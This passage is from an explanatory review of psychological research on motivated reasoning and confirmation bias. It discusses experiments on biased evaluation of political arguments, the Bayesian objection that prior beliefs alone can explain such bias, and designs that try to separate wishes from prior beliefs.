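Edwards and Smith explained this without appealing to people's wishes. In their model, reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader deliberately searches memory for material that would undermine it, which takes time. They noted that a motive might trigger this search, but they didn't include one in their model and left the question to later research.

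One of their findings does point toward motives. The size and form of the bias depended on whether people held their beliefs with emotional conviction, and it is not obvious why conviction should matter if the belief alone causes the bias. But in the survey for the first experiment, students who felt more strongly about an issue also reported knowing more about it. People who know more have more counterarguments and may need more time to go through them.

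The political scientists Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, thought one-sentence arguments would not arouse much feeling. They took their arguments from political parties and campaign groups, including the National Rifle Association and the civil rights organisation NAACP. In two studies, 126 and 136 students rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The researchers asked them to set their feelings aside and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

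Participants spent only one or two seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was larger among those who knew a lot about politics or had strong attitudes, who took 25 to 50 per cent longer. Participants with little knowledge and weak attitudes spent longer on arguments they agreed with. So unwelcome arguments don't always get more scrutiny. People probably also need to care about the subject and know enough to argue back.

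In the second study, participants listed their thoughts about four of the arguments. They had more thoughts about the arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of these were critical. The simplest version of the quantity account doesn't easily explain this. If people only think for longer, and think fairly, some of their extra thoughts about a decent argument should support it. The car review example avoids this problem only by assuming that the man spends his time looking for flaws. Ditto's account similarly assumes that unwelcome news makes people look for other explanations.

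In another part of the experiment, Taber and Lodge let participants open eight of 16 arguments on a computer screen, each hidden behind a label naming the group it came from. The most politically knowledgeable third chose arguments from their own side 70 to 75 per cent of the time. When they opened an argument from the other side, they spent over five seconds longer on it. A person can therefore give each unwelcome argument more thought but read fewer of them, so it isn't clear which side gets more thought in total.

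Taber and Lodge also found better evidence of attitude polarization than Lord and colleagues had in the capital-punishment experiment. They measured attitudes with the same six questions before and after, rather than asking participants whether they had changed their minds. Among the most knowledgeable participants who rated arguments about affirmative action, attitudes became about 27 per cent more extreme on average. Participants whose ratings most favoured their own side became more extreme on both issues, while those who rated the arguments more evenly showed no significant change.

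But Taber and Lodge measured their participants' attitudes rather than assigning them, so they described the work as closer to a quasi-experiment. Supporters of gun control presumably want it to work and believe that it does. Either the desire or the belief could make them spend longer on a leaflet from the National Rifle Association.

### Whether people think more or think differently

An earlier model by Arie Kruglanski resembles Ditto's account. Kruglanski described forming a belief as proposing and testing hypotheses, which could in principle go on forever. At some point a person "freezes": they settle on a hypothesis and stop considering others. Someone who wants a particular answer will freeze as soon as they reach it, but keep testing hypotheses if they reach a different one.

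Kunda objected that goals also affect what people recall and which rules they apply, so two people could think for the same amount of time and still reach different conclusions. Psychologists call this view a quality-of-processing account.

On Ditto's account, the man's wish changes how many minutes he spends on each car review, but not the 20 per cent chance per minute. On Kunda's account, the wish can change the 20 per cent. While reading the critical review, he might remember that a small sample is a poor guide, a rule that might never occur to him while reading the favourable one.

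This suggests an experiment in which the man spends exactly three minutes on each review. If only the amount of thought matters, he should find the flaw 49 per cent of the time in both, and the bias should disappear. If his wish also affects which rules come to mind, he should still find more flaws in the critical review. But it is easier to control how long someone looks at a page than how hard they think about it. He could spend two of his three minutes on the favourable review daydreaming.

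Edwards and Smith thought their results already counted against Kunda. As they read her, a supporter of the death penalty searches memory for evidence that it deters murder, whichever argument he has just seen, so he should take the same time and report the same number of thoughts in both cases. Their students took longer and reported more thoughts when they disagreed with the argument. But this reading of her theory seems too narrow. The computer program she wrote with Paul Thagard already required more examples before accepting an unwelcome generalisation, and collecting more examples takes longer. Kunda can allow that people work harder on unwelcome conclusions, as long as that isn't all they do.

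Some of the evidence for Kunda's view is hard to explain by the amount of thought alone. In the memory experiments of 1990, students who had reason to value introversion recalled introverted memories faster than other students did. They had seen no unwelcome result to scrutinize, and a longer or more careful search wouldn't explain their faster recall of the memories they wanted.

Memory's contribution to motivated reasoning in general is less certain. Hutmacher and colleagues report a meta-analysis in which people remembered information better when it suited their preferences, but the overall effect was small and varied considerably between studies. They point out that people sometimes have good reason to remember unwelcome information, because they need to know what they are arguing against. More recent work suggests that selective memory often plays only a minor part. This should be a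 bigger problem for Kunda's account than for Ditto's, although remembering an article is not quite the same task as recalling one's own past.

The quality of thinking can also change in ways that don't involve memory. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of someone judging two politicians who have both behaved badly. This person compares the politician they dislike with how politicians ought to behave, and the one they like with how other politicians actually behave. Neither comparison seems to need more thought than the other, but the disliked politician ends up looking terrible and the liked one looks normal.

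In their 2025 review, Hutmacher and colleagues conclude that the two accounts are compatible. An unwelcome claim may make people think harder and also change how they think. They also consider the accounts difficult to separate, because this would require theories that specify when each process occurs, experiments that vary those conditions, and measures that reflect only one of the processes. Reading times don't meet the last requirement, because a student who spends five extra seconds on an argument against gun control may be checking it more thoroughly or applying a rule that she wouldn't have applied to her own side. The reviewers suggest that researchers first observe more closely what people think as they evaluate information, and only then try to measure what each process contributes.

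## Confirmation bias and the attempt to separate wishes from prior beliefs, 1990 to 2026

Near the end of her 1990 article, Kunda brought wishes and prior beliefs much closer together by suggesting that a wish may only lead people to ask a question. A student who would like to be outgoing asks herself "Am I extraverted?", and a man with a date on Friday asks himself whether the woman is nice. They may then think as they would about any other question, and tend to answer yes because of how people usually test ideas.

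### How a question can favour one answer

People tend to test a hypothesis by looking for cases in which it would hold, which psychologists call a positive test strategy. This is often sensible. A man who wonders whether mushrooms make him ill should start with the days when he ate mushrooms. But the strategy can mislead people who have evidence on both sides. Suppose a student was outgoing at ten parties and avoided people at ten others. She will think of the first ten if she asks herself whether she is extraverted, and of the other ten if she asks whether she is introverted.

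Kunda cited a 1979 experiment by Mark Snyder and Nancy Cantor in which nobody had an obvious reason to want either answer. Participants read a detailed account of someone's behaviour. Several days later, some judged whether the person would suit a job for an extravert, and others whether the person would suit a job for an introvert. Before answering, they listed all the relevant facts they could remember. Each group tended to list facts that made the person suitable for the job it was considering, and rated the person as more suitable for that job than the other group did. Sanitioso found the same pattern in 1989 when people answered questions about themselves. Those who considered whether they were extraverted remembered more extraverted behaviour, and judged themselves more extraverted, than those who considered whether they were introverted.

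People don't seem to look for opposing evidence unless something prompts them to. In a 1980 study by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people who gave reasons for their answers to general-knowledge questions were no more confident than before, presumably because they had already thought of those reasons. Giving reasons against their answers made them less confident. This may also explain why, in the 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, imagining the opposite result removed a bias that remained when people were told to be fair. Someone trying to be fair can still consider only one side unless prompted to imagine the other.

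If a wish affects only which question people ask themselves, little distinguishes motivated reasoning from confirmation bias. A man who hopes his car is reliable and a man who expects it to be would both ask "Is my car reliable?" and search their memories in the same way. Kunda accepted this, and thought every example in her review could have arisen this way. She pointed out that readers in her study with Sherman had examined an implausible claim about as critically as a threatening one. Similarly, Steven Neuberg and Susan Fiske found in 1987 that people paid more attention to information about someone when it contradicted their expectations, and that the increase was about as large as when their own reward depended on that person.

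But Kunda left open the possibility that a wish does more. It might keep people questioning an unwelcome study. If the method turns out to be fine, they can ask whether the researcher is incompetent, and then whether the results are weak. A wish might also make people search harder for supporting evidence or suppress evidence against the conclusion they want. Kunda also suggested that apparently neutral expectations may contain a wish, since giving up a long-held belief can be unpleasant in itself.

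Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning can have different causes even if they work in the same way. A woman convinced she is seriously ill counts every headache as a symptom and forgets the weeks without one. She would love to be wrong, so this is confirmation bias without a wish for the conclusion. A father whose son has stolen before expects that the boy took some missing money. He badly wants his son to be innocent, so he accepts a weak alibi that confirmation bias would have made him doubt. The father's case is more useful for research because his wish and his expectation conflict, but this is less common in politics, where people mostly want to be right about what they already believe.

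### The Bayesian objection

Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how much a prior belief can explain without any wish. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that a new bus lane has shortened journeys in her town, and she reads a study of it. She thinks that such a study has an 80 per cent chance of being sound. A sound study always reports the truth, while the result of an unsound one is no better than a coin flip. If the study agrees with her, the probability that it is sound is

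$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{agrees}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.72}{0.82} \approx 0.88$$

If it disagrees with her, the probability is

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{disagrees}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.08}{0.18} \approx 0.44$$

She should think the study twice as likely to be sound if it agrees with what she already believes, whether or not she likes the bus lane.

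She is still willing to learn. If the study disagrees with her, her confidence in the bus lane should fall from 90 per cent to 50, and a similar study that agrees with her should then bring it back to 90. The example therefore explains lopsided ratings like those in the 1979 capital-punishment experiment, but explaining attitude polarization requires further assumptions.

In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued that research on political bias often fails to separate wishes from prior beliefs, because information that suits someone's party usually also fits what that person already believes. Aileen Oeberst and Roland Imhoff went further in 2023, proposing that many biases with separate names come from a few basic beliefs, such as "I am good" or "my group is good", combined with a general tendency to process information in line with one's beliefs. On their account, a wish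 may strengthen a bias but isn't necessary for it.

One reply is that the prior beliefs may themselves be products of motivated reasoning, as the psychologist Keith Stanovich suggested in 2021. The woman may be 90 per cent sure about the bus lane because she campaigned for it and has spent two years finding reasons to think it works. Bayes' rule starts from the 90 per cent and can't justify it. The reply may well be right about many people, but an experiment that starts when she opens the study provides no evidence of how she became so sure. She might instead have heard about the bus lane from neighbours she had good reason to trust. To show that wishes are responsible, researchers would have to observe the belief forming or change the wish alone.

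### Rating a study before knowing its result

The largest summary of experiments on political bias, a meta-analysis by Ditto et al. (2019), was designed to test whether liberals and conservatives are equally biased. It did not try to separate the effects of wishes from those of prior beliefs. It statistically combined the results of 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. Each experiment presented information that was as similar as possible except for which political side it favoured. In some, researchers changed which party supported a policy, and in others they changed the result of a scientific study. The meta-analysis found bias in both groups.

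With so many participants, chance is an unlikely explanation, but combining experiments does not remove a weakness they share. The woman with the bus lane would appear biased in any experiment that changed a study's result, and a voter who thinks her party usually gets welfare policy right has a reason to prefer the policy it supports.

In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) reported four experiments with 4,010 participants. Some participants judged a study's methods before they knew its result, and others judged them afterwards. If people with different opinions agree about the methods until they learn the result, different standards for research can't fully explain their later disagreement.

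In one of these experiments, described in Celniker's *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022), 501 people first reported how much they supported the death penalty and how well they thought it deterred violent crime. They then read about a comparison of murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states. Only one state in each pair had the death penalty, and in eight pairs that state had the lower murder rate. Participants rated, for example, whether ten pairs were enough and whether murder rates are a good measure of violent crime.

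Support for the death penalty had almost no relation to these ratings among people who did not know the result. Among those who did, each extra point of support on a seven-point scale went with a rating 0.26 points higher, a difference of about 1.6 points between the strongest opponents and the strongest supporters. The ratings were also on a seven-point scale. In an experiment on whether liberals or conservatives are more biased, people's feelings about the two sides were related even to ratings from people who did not know the result, for reasons Celniker could not explain, but the relation was stronger among those who knew it.

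A reader with no wishes could also change her rating after learning the result. The woman with the bus lane would put the chance that the study is sound at 80 per cent beforehand, then raise it to 88 if the study agreed with her or lower it to 44 if it disagreed. Celniker likewise found that most of the bias came from harsher ratings of unwelcome studies, but this pattern doesn't require a wish.

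Celniker replies that many of the questions were about specific features of the research. The sample was ten pairs of states regardless of the murder rates, so an unwelcome result is no reason to call it too small. This is a good answer for sample size, but the overall score also included broader questions, such as how valid the participant would find the results. A prior belief can reasonably affect a judgment of validity.

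Better evidence that wishes bias people's ratings comes from comparing what people supported with what they thought was true. *Of preferences and priors* reports that preferences and prior beliefs each biased the ratings independently. But in the death-penalty experiment the two were strongly correlated (0.72), and Celniker measured each with a single question. One question measures a belief only roughly, so someone's support for the death penalty may also reflect beliefs about it that the belief question missed.

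Participants who judged a study without knowing its unwelcome result tended to find it more credible, but in three of the four experiments they did not change their minds about the subject significantly more than other participants did.

In *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment*, Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024) conclude that both motivation and cognition contribute to political bias. They recommend that researchers measure what predicts the bias and how it works, rather than argue about whether it is rational. Kunda (1990) similarly thought it might be more useful to study the mechanisms that wishes and expectations share than to keep trying to tell them apart.

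### Making prior beliefs equal

Other researchers have kept trying, and some have found better ways to do it. Michael Thaler designed an experiment, which Little and Nunnari (2025) describe in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, that prevents prior beliefs from favouring either message. Participants gave an estimate that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message that the true figure was higher or lower than their estimate, and judged whether to trust it. In the bus-lane calculation, this amounts to replacing the 90 per cent with 50:

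$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{higher}) = P(\text{sound} \mid \text{lower}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

Participants should have trusted both messages equally, but they tended to trust the one that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted. This result directly answers the Bayesian objection, although Little and Nunnari point out that most political information does not come in this form.

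In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) used invented loyalties to make prior knowledge equal in two experiments with 1,411 American adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a fake personality test that seemed to place them on Team Spain or Team Greece, but the researchers had assigned the teams at random and left some participants without one. Participants then judged whether statements were true, such as one that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece.

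Hubeny and colleagues used signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people can tell true statements from false ones and how readily they accept statements in general. Suppose someone on Team Spain accepts 70 per cent of true statements that flatter Spain and 40 per cent of false ones. When statements flatter Greece, she accepts 60 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the false ones. By this method, she is equally good at telling true from false in both cases, but has a lower threshold for accepting statements that flatter Spain. The researchers found that people did have a lower threshold for statements that favoured their team, although the teams did not differ in what they already knew.

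Ordinary differences in knowledge can't explain that, because people learn nothing about Nobel prizes from being randomly assigned to Team Spain. Oeberst and Imhoff's account is harder to rule out. Someone who has just learned that she belongs with Spain may immediately come to believe that her group is good, and then accept statements that fit this belief. It is also possible that people who had no idea whether a statement was true guessed in their team's favour because doing so had no downside.

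### Giving people a side to argue

Little and Nunnari tested for motivated reasoning by changing the order in which people received information. Suppose a voter thinks a proposal is as likely to be good as bad, so the odds are 1 to 1. Her party's endorsement triples the odds that it is good, and an argument against it halves them. The odds end up at 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent, whichever she hears first. But if the endorsement makes her want the proposal to be good, she may ignore an argument that comes after it, and the odds would stay at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. An endorsement should therefore have a larger effect when it comes first, but only if it changes how she treats the argument.

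They tested this with 1,500 Democrats and Republicans and six real ballot proposals, such as one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully present it as having support from either one. Participants also read a reason for or against the proposal. Their support was about 12 points higher out of 100 when the endorsement came from their own party rather than the other, more than twice the effect of reading a favourable reason rather than an unfavourable one. But the effect was no larger when participants saw the endorsement before the reason. It was 0.8 points smaller, which was not statistically significant. Participants relied heavily on their party, but the researchers found no sign that its endorsement distorted how they treated the reasons.

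In another experiment with 1,500 people, Little and Nunnari left out the parties and assigned each participant at random to argue for or against a proposal. Everyone read four short pieces of information and wrote an argument, with a bonus if it was persuasive. People who learned their side only after reading ended up 7.1 points more favourable to the proposal if they had argued for it than if they had argued against it. The gap was 4.7 points larger among people who learned their side before reading.

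The 7.1 points might come from writing the argument, or from wanting to appear consistent with it. Neither explains the extra 4.7 points very well, because everyone wrote an argument whether they learned their side early or late. Prior beliefs are a poor explanation too, because a coin flip is not evidence about whether a proposal is good. An unplanned analysis suggests that about half of the extra effect arose during reading, as people who already knew their side moved toward it. They did not remember helpful information significantly better, so there is little sign of the biased memory that Kunda proposed.

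Little and Nunnari chose proposals without strong party associations, so the lack of an order effect from endorsements may not extend to a subject like abortion. They also acknowledge that their method would miss a wish that had shaped people's prior beliefs but not how they treated new information. They think almost no design could detect such a wish, so Stanovich's reply to the Bayesian objection may be right but very hard to test.

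The results also bear on a common defence of motivated reasoning in politics, which compares partisans to press secretaries. A press secretary looks for the best case for one side but has to respect the facts enough to be believed. This could explain why partisans often accept claims that distress them, such as that the country is falling apart under the other party, because those claims help them argue for their side. Defenders of this view share Kunda's complaint that critics assume whatever prior beliefs they need, and argue for preferring the theory that explains more with fewer assumptions.

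The argument experiment supports the comparison, since people who had a case to make became biased toward it. But if partisans automatically acted as press secretaries, their party's endorsement alone should have made them dismiss opposing reasons. Little and Nunnari found no sign that it did.

Kunda's suggestion about questions could still explain the effect of being given a side. Someone who has to argue for ranked-choice voting will probably ask "What is good about it?" and read with that question in mind, as Snyder and Cantor's participants did when they judged someone's suitability for a job. To test this, researchers could ask some participants to look for the advantages of a proposal without giving them a side or a bonus. If their views shifted as far as those of people who had to argue for it, the question alone would be enough to explain the effect. If their views shifted less, the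 wish to win the argument would also contribute.
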